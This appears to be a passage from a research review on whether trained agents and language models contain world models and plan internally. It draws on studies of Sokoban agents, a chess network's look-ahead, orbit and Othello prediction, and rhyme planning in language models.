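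Richens and colleagues give a good argument that the recovered probabilities must come from the agent's policy rather than from the observer's procedure. A powerful probe can compute an answer that is not in the network, but researchers usually train a probe for one network. The recovery procedure is the same for every agent and environment, and it learns about the environment only from the agent's choices. The agent may still be unable to use the probabilities for anything else. If someone asked the table agent to open the gate within two minutes, it would have no entry to look up.

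A better argument for an internal simulator starts from the theorem's stated assumption that the agent is competent at every goal up to depth n. Cifuentes points out that the number of such goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. No table could cover them all at depth 51, so the agent would need something more compact, as it would for Sokoban boards. That could be a planner with a simulator, but it could also be a set of rules. This argument is about storage and is not part of the proof, which uses only a small subset of the goals.

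Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "no model-free path" to general agents, and they hope people can make capable agents safer by extracting their world models. They are right that training a general agent must be at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its environment, since the policy must contain the same information. It doesn't follow that every general agent runs a simulator when it makes a choice.

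The recovered model may also leave out some causes. Suppose a light and a buzzer always come on together. An agent can achieve goals that involve both without knowing which one triggers the other, but it would need to know this if someone cut the wire between them. Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent which can adapt to enough changes of this kind must have learned an approximate causal model.

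### Agents outside the premises

MuZero and many other game-playing programs have one fixed objective in each game, so an observer can't ask them to choose between goals. The theorem doesn't apply to them, although they may still contain world models. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies agents that receive no explicit description of their task and see only their own history. Any information these agents have about the environment must be in their memory.

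The failure rate is another demanding premise because it has to hold for every goal. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves similar results for agents that only do well on average, including agents that randomise their actions. His proofs also reduce prediction to a series of binary bets. If an agent sees the full state and does well on average, one can approximately recover the transition probabilities. If it sees only part of the state, it must have a memory that works like a set of beliefs about the rest.

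Outside games and simulations, environments change over time and many actions are irreversible. Richens and colleagues expect the limits on agents to be stronger in more realistic environments, but their theorem doesn't establish this. The procedure can also miss a model, because an agent with an accurate simulator and a bad planner may fail so many goals that its choices reveal little of what it knows.

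### Looking at the world instead of predicting it

In "Intelligence without representation" (1991), Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model. An agent that keeps observing its surroundings can respond to what it finds without having predicted it. Richens and colleagues describe his view as being that all intelligent behaviour can emerge in this way, without explicit representations of the world. They grant that the success of model-free agents across many tasks has largely supported this view, although there is growing evidence that such agents learn implicit models.

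The theorem's goals are designed so that looking doesn't help, because the robot has to take its first step before it pulls the lever. If it could pull the lever a hundred times first, it could count the openings and usually choose correctly without having stored an estimate in advance. The theorem is therefore a good reply to Brooks only for tasks in which an agent must commit early and can't try again. Many everyday tasks let an agent try something, see what happens and correct it. Richens and colleagues accept that when an environment is too hard to model in advance, agents will need to learn during the task and will be limited by how fast they can interact with the environment.

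The theorem also doesn't cover agents with only immediate goals. Because a table can contain the required information, the theorem doesn't show that an agent needs the explicit representations that Brooks considered unnecessary.

### Accurate predictions without the expected model

Kepler predicted the positions of the planets by treating their orbits as ellipses. Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity, which also applied to problems that Kepler's geometry did not cover. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a neural network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

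Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect, with an R² (the share of variation the predictions account for) above 0.9999. They then trained it further on a small number of examples to predict the gravitational force on a planet. A network that already represented the planets' motion in Newton's terms should learn this task easily, because the force depends in a simple way on the masses and the distance.

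The predicted forces were inaccurate. Vafa and colleagues searched for a formula that fitted them and got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One formula was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which depends on one mass and not on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law every time when applied to a comparison model that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

They ran a similar test on the board game Othello. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, so they gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained networks on a few examples to predict the labels. A network that uses the board should give the same answer for two sequences that lead to the same board, and should often give different answers for different boards. The test scores each of these properties from 0, for an uninformative network, to 1.

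| Network | Same board, before → after Othello training | Different boards, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.708 → 0.703 | 0.843 → 0.624 |
| LSTM | 0.438 → 0.563 | 0.681 → 0.610 |
| Mamba | 0.303 → 0.682 | 0.929 → 0.728 |

Vafa and colleagues studied three networks trained to predict moves in Othello. About 90% of the networks' top predictions were legal moves, but the training had made all three worse at telling boards apart. The networks tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. When the researchers trained a network to reconstruct the board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves.

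This finding is compatible with the earlier evidence that an Othello network tracks the board. A network may represent the board and use that representation to predict legal moves, yet not rely on it when learning a new task from a few examples.

The results don't contradict Richens and colleagues either, because the networks were trained to predict sequences and did not have to achieve a range of goals. The two groups also mean different things by "world model". Richens and colleagues mean an accurate estimate of what happens next, and the orbit network has one for orbits like those it was trained on. Accurate prediction evidently doesn't guarantee a world model in Vafa and colleagues' sense, which requires a network to organise its predictions around the true state of the system so that it can apply them to new tasks.

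Their test can only detect a model that someone has specified in advance, so a network that fails it may have learned a different one. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found evidence of this. They trace part of the orbit network's failure to how its data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token, so the network had to learn from scratch which intervals were close together. It learned this only roughly, which would have made it hard to calculate distances, let alone forces.

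Liu and colleagues gave their own transformers exact coordinates for simpler orbits, and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. They then varied how many past positions a network could use. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the forces less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, the probes recovered the forces almost perfectly (0.999) and the dimensions of the ellipse less well (about 0.9). The network that used 100 positions seems to have learned something like Kepler's model, and it made more accurate predictions.

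The networks may not use what the probes found. Even if they do, a network trained to predict accurately may learn a model that is less useful for planning. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that fits curves to past positions will fail in situations unlike its training data. A spacecraft's planner has to predict what would happen if the craft fired its engine. An ellipse fitted to the craft's past positions doesn't account for the engine's thrust, whereas a model that calculates forces could include it.

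## Planning inside networks trained to play games

Researchers have to examine a network's internals to find out whether it plans, so they have looked for small networks that play games in which a hasty move does lasting damage. Much of this work uses Sokoban, usually with an 8×8 grid, four boxes and four target squares. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which roughly means that nobody expects to find a fast method that solves every level.

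### A model-free agent that benefits from waiting

The best-studied Sokoban network is DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), which Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It lays out its activations like the board, with 32 numbers for every square in each of three layers. To update a square, a layer mainly uses the numbers at that square and its eight neighbours. The network runs all three layers three times before each move, and researchers call each pass a tick. It also keeps its activations from one move to the next, so it can continue an earlier computation.

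In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a DRC agent on 900,000 levels for 250 million steps. The agent received a reward of 1 for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing the level, with penalties of 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for every step. The training was model-free, and no reward depended on predicting a board. After training, the agent solved 97.3% of levels it had never seen.

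People suspected that DRC was planning because it does better when it has to wait before moving. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that Guez's agent solved 4.7% more levels when it saw the first board ten times before it could move. A trained DRC agent also often pauses for a few steps without being forced to. But extra time can also help a network that isn't planning, for instance by letting it resolve a conflict between rules of thumb.

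To avoid this ambiguity, Bush and colleagues set three conditions for planning: the agent must form plans, meaning sequences of possible future actions; it must evaluate them by predicting their consequences; and the plans must influence what it does. These conditions are easier to meet than a definition that requires a separate planner and simulator, because the agent may predict consequences by any method and doesn't need a separate world model.

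### Reading a plan from the activations

Bush and colleagues looked for two pieces of information about each square: how the player will next step onto it, and which way the player will next push a box off it. Each has five possible values, the four directions and "never". The correct value depends on what the agent does later, so the researchers could fill it in only after the level ended.

The main linear probe reads only the agent's 32 activations at one square, so it can't work out a route from a copy of the whole board. It performed far better than a probe given the actual contents of the same square. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to the input improved the board probe a lot but the activation probe hardly at all. The agent apparently stores information about what will happen at a square at the matching position in its activations.

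The probes' predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected paths from boxes to targets, and some form a complete solution early in the level. The box paths contain fewer mistakes than the player's paths. Bush and colleagues think the agent works out the box routes first and then fits the player's movements around them.

Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent stores a list of moves to carry out in order, such as left, left, up, right. They trained probes on a whole layer to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These probes had 64 times as many parameters as the single-square ones but did only slightly better than probes given the board as input, so the researchers rejected the idea. A failed probe is only weak evidence, but the result suggests that the agent's plan is organized more by location on the board than by time step.

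### How the plan develops

The second condition, evaluation, is the hardest to test. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and read the plan after each tick. The plan's arrows matched the agent's later behaviour increasingly well. This shows that the plan moved closer to what the agent would do, but not necessarily that the plan improved. However, the agent also solved more levels after waiting, and in versions saved during training, this benefit appeared reliably only once the probes could decode the plan well.

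The arrows also show how the plan grows. Some paths extend from a box towards a target, and others from a target back towards a box, until the two meet. Several paths can grow during the same tick. Bush and colleagues describe this as parallel bidirectional search. MuZero's tree search instead starts from the present position and adds one imagined position at a time. Bidirectional search suits Sokoban because the boxes and targets are obvious starting points.

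Some paths change in ways that look like evaluation. In one level, the arrows first lead a box down a short corridor to a target. This route would fail because the box would block the corridor and keep the player from getting behind it to push. Over the next few ticks, a longer route replaces it. In other levels, the arrows for two boxes lead to the same target until one box's arrows switch to another.

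Bush and colleagues call this evidence qualitative. They give five examples of each pattern, all from levels they designed to make the plans easy to see. When a route disappears, the agent may have evaluated and rejected it, but some fixed rule may instead have favoured a competing route.

A more systematic test used levels with a box and a target at the end of a corridor, and another target at its entrance with a box beside it. Pushing the nearby box onto the nearby target is the obvious first move, but it blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. The test had 80 levels at each of four corridor lengths (2, 6, 10 and 14 squares). The agent needed zero, one, two and three steps of waiting, respectively, to solve at least half the levels at each length. Each extra step gives it three ticks and lets it handle corridors about four squares longer, as one would expect if the plan grows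 back from the far end roughly a square at a time.

This is good evidence that information about the far end has to reach the entrance before the agent makes the right choice. It is weaker evidence of search, because each layer of DRC mostly passes information between neighbouring squares. Even a network that did no searching might need longer to respond to something further away. (DRC does have a component that pools information from the whole board, so distance need not always matter.)

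The agent also plans on boards unlike any in its training. It plans routes when there are five or six boxes, and even when the player is missing from the board, although it sometimes loses those routes for unexplained reasons. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the agent found another. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, it sometimes kept the longer one. Bush and colleagues suggest that it may treat some routes as finished and stop looking for better ones.

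### Changing the plan to change the behaviour

To test the third condition, Bush and colleagues edited the agent's plan. They built 200 levels in which the player could reach the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which one box could reach a target by a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations at each square on the short route. At the start of the long route, they added the vector for the direction that leads along it. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

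| Layer edited | Player's path, probe vectors | Player's path, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The edits to the player's path nearly always worked, and the edits to the box's route usually did. The random vectors sometimes worked too, and their success varied widely between sets, so the edits' exact advantage over them is uncertain. In the first layer, the advantage for box routes was only about 25 points.

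The edits gave a direction only for the start of the long route. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the network then filled in the rest of the route in the agent's plan. The edits succeeded less often when the short route was not marked as "never", especially for the player's path.

Another experiment used 200 levels with a blockable corridor, none of which the agent could solve without waiting. The researchers added a single arrow showing the player stepping into the corridor, which the agent's plan would contain if it had already worked back from the far end. The agent then solved many of the levels without waiting. It moved the nearby box out of the way, although the edit had not changed the arrows for that box.

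The results also depended on the layer. In layer 2, adding an arrow for the player worked well, while adding one that moved the box aside worked no better than adding a random vector. In layer 3, the arrow for the box worked much better than the one for the player. Bush and colleagues infer that the network checks for conflicts between the player's path and the boxes' routes in layer 2 or just after it, then adjusts those routes in layer 3.

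This is the strongest evidence that the parts of the plan depend on one another. It does not fully test whether the agent compares options, because the added arrow changed what the agent was going to do, not the predicted result of a move. That change could produce the new behaviour even if the agent had never predicted the result of blocking the corridor.

### The weights that extend a route

Taufeeque and colleagues went further and traced how a DRC agent builds its plan. They had trained the agent on 10×10 boards for an earlier paper, and they inspected its channels instead of training probes. Each of the network's three layers holds 32 numbers for each square, and a channel is one of those numbers taken across the whole board, so there are 96 channels. In 59 of them, a high value at a square meant that the player or a box would later move from there in a particular direction, or in one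 of several. The researchers called these path channels. They couldn't interpret 21 of the other 37.

To test these labels, they erased what a group of channels had carried over from earlier steps, while letting the network recompute what it could from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels this way cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. Erasing a random 37 path channels still cut the share by 41.3%, so the difference wasn't just due to the number of channels. The path channels therefore hold information that the agent needs from one step to the next.

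Taufeeque and colleagues also edited the channels at 10,000 moments of play to make the agent choose a different action. This worked 86.3% of the time with the channels for box movement and 53.2% with those for player movement. They attribute the lower figure to having included moments when the player was pushing a box, since the player channels don't affect the action then. Edits with probe vectors worked less often, 82.5% of the time for box movement and 20.7% for player movement.

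In a simple case, a box is four squares to the left of a target with open floor between them, and the route grows from both ends. One set of weights responds to the box and raises activity in the "right" channel next to it. Another set responds to the target and raises activity in the same channel on the squares leading up to it. Extension weights then copy this activity one square at a time, rightwards from the box and leftwards from the target, until the two segments join. The weights that start a turn are weaker, so the network tends to go straight for as long as it can.

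Walls and other obstacles put negative values into the path channels, which stop a route from growing through the obstacles. The extension weights also carry these negative values back along the route, erasing its last few steps so that an alternative can grow. When two routes conflict, the one with the stronger activity suppresses the other. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar extension weights in four other networks trained from different random starting points.

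This account answers part of the objection to the pictures of changing plans. The network has a mechanism that removes routes when they run into an obstacle, and the researchers identified the weights responsible. But checking whether a route is blocked is a limited kind of evaluation, and it doesn't show that the network estimates and compares how good complete routes would be.

The researchers also used this account to change the agent's abilities. Long routes tend to fade before they are complete, so the researchers multiplied the extension weights by 1.4. The agent then solved a 40×40 level, although it had trained only on 10×10 boards. They report this for one level, so it doesn't show how reliable the method is, but a change based on a wrong account of the mechanism would have been unlikely to work.

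### Whether DRC contains a separate simulator

A programmer can give MuZero's simulator any position and move and get a prediction, or connect it to a different planner. Nobody has found a part of DRC that can be used this way. DRC's extension weights encode some of what a simulator needs, such as the fact that pushing a box right moves it one square right, but the same weights are also used to propose the next push. Applying them extends the plan and predicts the box's new position in a single step, with no separate query to a simulator.

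DRC also doesn't seem to simulate one board after another. It puts the routes for all the boxes on a single map, with limited information about their order. For example, if two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, it stores the later direction in a long-term channel until the first box has passed. A simulator that returned whole boards would automatically show that moving one box had blocked another or trapped the player. DRC seems to need additional mechanisms to detect such conflicts.

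Bush and colleagues say the agent applies a learned search to a learned, "implicit" model of its environment. Taufeeque and colleagues make the narrower claim that the extension weights represent part of a transition model. Both descriptions are reasonable if a planner and a simulator can share weights. Neither study supports the mechanistic reading if it requires a simulator that one could remove and use elsewhere.

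Another experiment could help separate prediction from intention. Researchers could add the network's signal for a wall at an open square, without changing the input or any of the arrows. If the agent then took a detour, a false belief about the board would have changed its plan. The "never" edits were similar, but they marked a square as one the agent would not use, rather than one it could not use.

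### Other networks and the choice of concepts

The grid-like layout of DRC's activations suits a puzzle on a grid, so the findings might not apply to other networks. Bush and colleagues ran the same three tests on a ResNet, which also keeps the layout of the board but has no memory or repeated ticks. It makes each decision in a single pass through 24 blocks of layers. The probes decoded the box routes most accurately at about the tenth block and the player's path at about the sixteenth, and editing the plan changed the agent's actions.

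These preliminary results bear on the doubts about whether a network can search in a single pass. A network without loops may be able to use successive layers in place of repeated ticks. The ResNet had a successful plan by the tenth block in two of four example levels. Early results from a simple version of Pac-Man also suggest that a DRC agent can plan in another game, although that game is also played on a grid. Bush and colleagues say it remains unknown whether an ordinary agent can learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

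Probes are also limited to finding what researchers train them to find. Bush and colleagues chose concepts tied to single squares because the effects of a Sokoban move are local. Guessing the right concepts would be much harder for a task without a board. Studying the path channels relies less on such guesses, since nobody had to choose a label before looking at them, but people still decided what each channel meant.

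In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of AI research agents a trained Sokoban agent and asked whether it formed plans, without showing them the earlier results of Bush and colleagues. The appendix divides those results into 11 items for marking the teams' findings, and is not a new test of the Sokoban agent. On average, the teams recovered 75.8% of the items. They found nearly all the results about probes but did not discover the agent's bidirectional search.

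Other AI systems recovered between 6.1% and 19.2%, and Du and Chung think one reason is that these systems chose unsuitable things to probe for at the start. A similar mistake in a less familiar network could easily lead researchers to conclude that it doesn't plan. The study adds little independent support for the original findings, because some of the models might have seen the original paper in training and Chung is an author of both studies.

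### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with tree search. Jenner and colleagues switched off the search and studied the network that suggests moves, a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It chooses a move in a single pass, yet it is rated over 2,600 on the chess website Lichess. The network treats each of the 64 squares the way a language model treats a position in a text, so researchers can examine which squares hold the information it uses.

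Many chess positions don't require looking ahead, so the team selected ones that probably do. They started with 900,000 puzzles that each have a single winning move and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved but a smaller, weaker version of it did not. They don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position.

In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to capture it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If Leela chose the knight move by looking ahead, its activations should contain information about the rook's later move to h4. Jenner and colleagues tested this by patching. For each puzzle, they found a second position in which one small change, such as a missing piece, strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then copied Leela's activations for one square in one layer from the second position into the first.

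The square that differed between the two positions mattered most in early layers, and the square where the first move lands mattered most in late layers. In the layers between, the most important square was often the one where the third move lands (h4 in the example). Patching that square in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most damaging of the other 61 squares in each puzzle reduced the log odds by 0.55 on average, enough to lower 50% to about 37%.

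Jenner and colleagues also found a component that carries this information between squares, an attention head in the twelfth layer. It often moves information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. When they blocked only this connection, one of 4,096 in the head, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A drop of 1.5 would lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Blocking the other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

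A simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in positions where Leela finds a single best line. This result alone would show only that the information is present, but together with the patching results and the blocked connection, it is good evidence that Leela represents a future move and uses it to choose the current one.

It is less clear that Leela simulates what happens in between. Jenner and colleagues identified 78 attention heads whose connections resemble the legal moves of knights, bishops or rooks, and they think the network uses these heads partly to work out what a piece could do from a square it hasn't reached. Like DRC's extension weights, these heads would hold some of the knowledge a simulator needs. But a chess simulator also has to predict the opponent's reply, and the square where the reply lands was not similarly important. Jenner and colleagues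 aren't sure why, but the replies in these puzzles may be too obvious to need much computation.

The choice of puzzles may also exaggerate the effect. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. This was true of 47% of the puzzles in the original collection. The results were weaker when the two squares differed, so part of the effect may be specific to sacrifices.

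These experiments followed only the best line of play, and a network can use a predicted line without comparing it with any other. Cruz (2025) extended the analysis in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and reports evidence that Leela considers several possible sequences of moves. This brings Leela closer to deliberation, which requires at least two candidates. Cruz also found that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, using similar mechanisms at different distances, but that its look-ahead varies greatly from one position to another. Seven moves is therefore its maximum depth rather than its typical one.

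Even when the network looks ahead, it may not act on the result. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the earlier analyses on "forgotten" puzzles, in which the network gives the correct move only a small remaining probability. It concludes that look-ahead still works in these puzzles but is overridden by learned priors. Finding a working look-ahead mechanism in a network is therefore not enough to predict which move it will play.

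## Planning ahead inside language models

The Sokoban agents earned rewards for finishing whole levels, so training could reinforce looking ahead. A language model learns mainly by predicting the next token and outputs one token at a time, so it is less clear why it would prepare for words it hasn't reached.

One reason for a language model to plan ahead is that the next token can depend on a later one. If a sentence begins "She works as" and the job will be "accountant", the next word should be "an", not "a". Training can also encourage preparation more directly, because when a model predicts a word badly, training also adjusts the processing at earlier positions that the later position reads from through attention.

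Preparation of this kind counts as latent planning if it happens in the hidden activations and not in a written chain of thought. The usual test is to have a model write a rhyming couplet. The model could write most of the second line freely and look for a rhyme at the end, or choose the rhyming word first and write towards it. Both methods can produce a good couplet, so it's impossible to tell from the text alone which one a model uses.

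### A rhyming word at the line break

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes couplets. They gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Maar, Paperno and colleagues describe this experiment, which inspired their own, in *What's the plan?* (2026).

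Lindsey's team read the activations with a transcoder, a second network that imitates the multi-layer perceptrons inside a model. In its simplest form, a transcoder takes the input h of one perceptron and computes

z = f(Wh + b)

m̂ = Vz + c

where m̂ approximates the perceptron's output, and training sets W, b, V and c. The list z is much longer than h, but training keeps nearly all of its entries at zero on any given input. Each entry is called a feature, and ideally it responds to only one thing, such as the word "rabbit". Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the tokens it makes more likely. They can then switch it off or turn it up and let the model continue.

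Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the newline token, the line break after "grab it", before the model had written any of the second line. When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with other rhymes, such as "habit", much more often. They could also make the model write a line containing "green", which doesn't rhyme with "grab it", by inserting a feature for that word. Jacopin (2026) reports in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* that inserted words appeared in the line in 70% of 25 poems, and that the intervention had no effect at other token positions.

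Suppressing "rabbit" also changed the middle of the line. One continuation was "His hunger was a powerful habit", which has no comparison to an animal. This is the most informative part of the result because it shows that the features at the line break influenced the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. If only the last word had changed, those features might just have stored the rhyme for use at the end of the line.

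Lindsey's team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have failed to capture the plan. Maar and colleagues add that the evidence is a few persuasive examples from one proprietary model, which nobody outside the company can check. Later studies have therefore used open models, whose weights anyone can download.

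### Two conditions for a plan

Earlier claims about latent planning relied mostly on decoding. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) review several decoding studies in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. Koyena Pal and colleagues recovered upcoming tokens from a model's activations in 2023, though they didn't call this planning. Nicky Pochinkov tried to decode the topic of the next paragraph just before a model began it. Zhichen Dong and colleagues asked models to write stories and trained probes on the models' activations over the prompt to predict what the stories would contain. Pochinkov and Dong's group both treated successful decoding as evidence of a plan.

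Hanna and Ameisen object that a model can contain information about later text without planning. If a model always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict many of its future tokens, but the model only has to add 2 each time. In ordinary text, too, the information may be a by-product of predicting the next token. A model in the middle of a weather report has to represent the topic to predict the next word. The topic also makes "rain" likely twenty words later, so a probe may predict "rain" better than chance.

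They therefore require latent planning to meet two conditions. The first, forward planning, is that the model has an internal representation of a word or concept that causes the model to produce that word or concept at least two tokens later. The second, backward planning, is that the same representation causes the model to write a context that suits the word.

Their example of a failure is "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent Austin when it processes "Texas", and erasing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later, which would satisfy the forward condition. But the representation probably did nothing to produce the word in between, "is", because that word can be predicted without knowing the capital.

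Hanna and Ameisen then tested a decoding claim like the one Dong and colleagues had made. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence introducing a new animal. A probe on the last token of the prompt predicted the animal fairly well in some models. In Llama-3-8B, which Dong's team had also used, the probe chose among the four most common animals and scored between 0.6 and 0.7, where 1 is perfect.

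Next, they replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The model switched to the other prompt's animal in fewer than 10% of cases, and usually the animal didn't change at all. The information the probe had found mostly did not control the choice. A model could still keep its plan at several positions, so replacing the activations at one might not be enough to change the animal. However, the sentences gave little sign of preparation. Before "fox", for example, one model wrote "small, curious", which would suit many animals.

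### "An" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen studied the choice between "a" and "an", where the context has to fit the word that comes next. They gave Qwen3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", after one completed example to show the format. A model that expects to write "accountant" should write "an" first.

All the models usually wrote "a" when it was correct. The two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, also wrote "a" every time "an" was correct. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters did better, and the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases where it was correct.

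In the 14-billion model, features for accounting and "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article, and they activated other features that promote "an". To test whether the features for the planned word affected the article, Hanna and Ameisen switched them off in cases the models had got right, and the probability of "an" fell. When they multiplied the features by five in cases the models had got wrong, the probability of "an" rose sharply, even in the 4- and 8-billion models. Boosting the same number of randomly chosen features did not have this effect. Neither change had much effect on "a", which the models seem to write by default.

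Hanna and Ameisen had to exclude a simpler explanation. The "accountant" feature might push the output towards "an" directly, just because the two words often occur together. They repeated the interventions while freezing all the other features, so that only this direct effect remained. The effects were much weaker, and boosting the features hurt as often as it helped. So the influence passes mainly through the intermediate "say an" features.

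Another objection is that a model might treat "an accountant" as one long word. Hanna and Ameisen reply with a second task, in which the model continues text like "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" and has to choose "is" or "are" before it writes the number. A model is less likely to store "is 1 dog left" as a single word. The smallest models could do the subtraction but wrote "there are 1 dog". Models with at least 8 billion parameters always chose the right verb, and features for the number 1 again helped to produce "is".

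These results meet both conditions, but over the shortest possible distance, since the planned word comes immediately after the word it influences. The mechanism also didn't appear everywhere. In Spanish, where a noun's gender determines whether "el" or "la" comes before it, even the larger models often chose the wrong one and had few features for the planned noun.

### Couplets in open models

To write a couplet, a model has to prepare further ahead. Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 first lines and had the Qwen3 models complete the couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, or about 80% if words that share only a vowel sound are included.

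Judging by its features, the model usually finds the rhyme late, with little sign of planning when it begins the second line. Towards the end of that line, features that detect an approaching line ending become active and direct attention back to the end of the first line. This activates features for a sound, such as "rhymes with -ayed", which lead to a word like "laid". When Hanna and Ameisen turned up the features for an approaching line ending too early, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two tokens sooner than usual.

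To test for forward planning, researchers suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and boosted the features for a different rhyme. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This result at least partly meets the condition for forward planning.

To test for backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen compared two versions of a couplet's second line, both without the last word. The model had written one normally and the other while they steered it towards a new rhyme. If the steered line had prepared for the new rhyme, the model should have found it easier to finish that line with a rhyming word than the normal one. With the steering still on, it did about equally well with both. They conclude that even the larger models seldom plan far ahead in couplets.

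Maar and colleagues reach a more generous conclusion from tests of 23 models in the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They steered each model at a single token at the end of the first line, using the difference between the average activations for two rhyme sounds. In nearly all the models, this produced the new rhyme about as often as the model rhymed without steering.

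Maar and colleagues also tested whether the second line alone leads to its rhyme. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, and asked each model to complete the rest. For example, "And stood for years, enduring every" had originally ended in "trick". All 23 models restored the original rhyme sound more often than chance. Lines that the researchers had steered towards a new sound led to that sound about as reliably. They describe implicit planning as "a universal mechanism", present in models with 1 billion parameters or more.

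The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to. Hanna and Ameisen left the steering on while the model chose its last word, and this strong signal may have hidden a smaller contribution from the rest of the line. The other test has no rhyme signal at that point, so it is more sensitive. But a line could pass that test even if only a word or two prepared for the rhyme. For example, after "enduring", Gemma2-9B normally continued with "every trick", but under steering it preferred "sun and rain", where "rain" is easy to guess from "sun and".

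Other evidence points to models preparing a few words ahead. Gemma2-9B has two attention heads that read the end of the first line while the model writes the second. In four test couplets, setting these heads' outputs to their values under steering reproduced 59% to 93% of the steering's effect on the next word. The heads have the same attention pattern throughout the line but make a large difference only at certain words, usually near the end. In the larger Qwen3 models, Hanna and Ameisen found a few features for specific words, such as "night", that were active before the model wrote "in the night". Turning up a feature for "dream" in ordinary stories sometimes led the model to write "had a recurring dream". Even in the 14-billion-parameter model, at most about 10% of the steered outputs contained the word, made sense and adapted the preceding words to it.

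### Where the model keeps the rhyme

Steering at the last word of the first line has another problem. If researchers change the activations for "brick" to resemble those for "pain", they may only change which word the model retrieves later to produce a rhyme, so the output could change even if the model had prepared nothing in advance. The line break is a better place to look because a newline has no sound of its own, so any rhyme information there must have come from somewhere else.

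Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared what can be decoded at this position with what the model causally uses. They first trained linear probes to predict the rhyming word a model would write. In the largest model they tested from each of three families (Qwen3-32B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B), probes at the line break did much better than probes at the words that followed.

Similar probes trained on ordinary text served as a control. Their accuracy fell steadily with distance, and eight tokens ahead they did no better than guessing from word frequencies. The rhyming word in the couplets was also about eight tokens past the line break on average, so the couplet result does not extend to ordinary text at a similar distance.

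Ma and Rui then used patching on pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They patched one position at a time and counted how often the model's ending rhymed with the other line's last word. The table shows the results of patching every layer at that position.

| Model | Patching the last word | Patching the line break |
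|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B depended on the information at the line break. In this model, patching the last word worked well in the early layers, but around layer 30 it stopped working and patching the line break began to work. The best single layer for patching the line break was layer 33, where 63% of the endings switched to the new rhyme. The 95% interval is wide (48% to 78%) because the test used only five pairs of lines and the rates for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%.

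A small number of attention heads move the rhyme from the last word to the line break. Ma and Rui ranked the heads by how strongly they attended from the line break to the last word. Patching any one head had no effect, and patching the top three together had almost none, but patching the top five together changed the rhyme 46% of the time.

In a stricter test of the route through these heads, Ma and Rui changed only the last word's activations and recorded the five heads' resulting outputs at the line break. They then inserted only those outputs into an otherwise normal run. This changed the rhyme in 57% of cases, about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole layer. Doing the same with randomly chosen heads had no effect.

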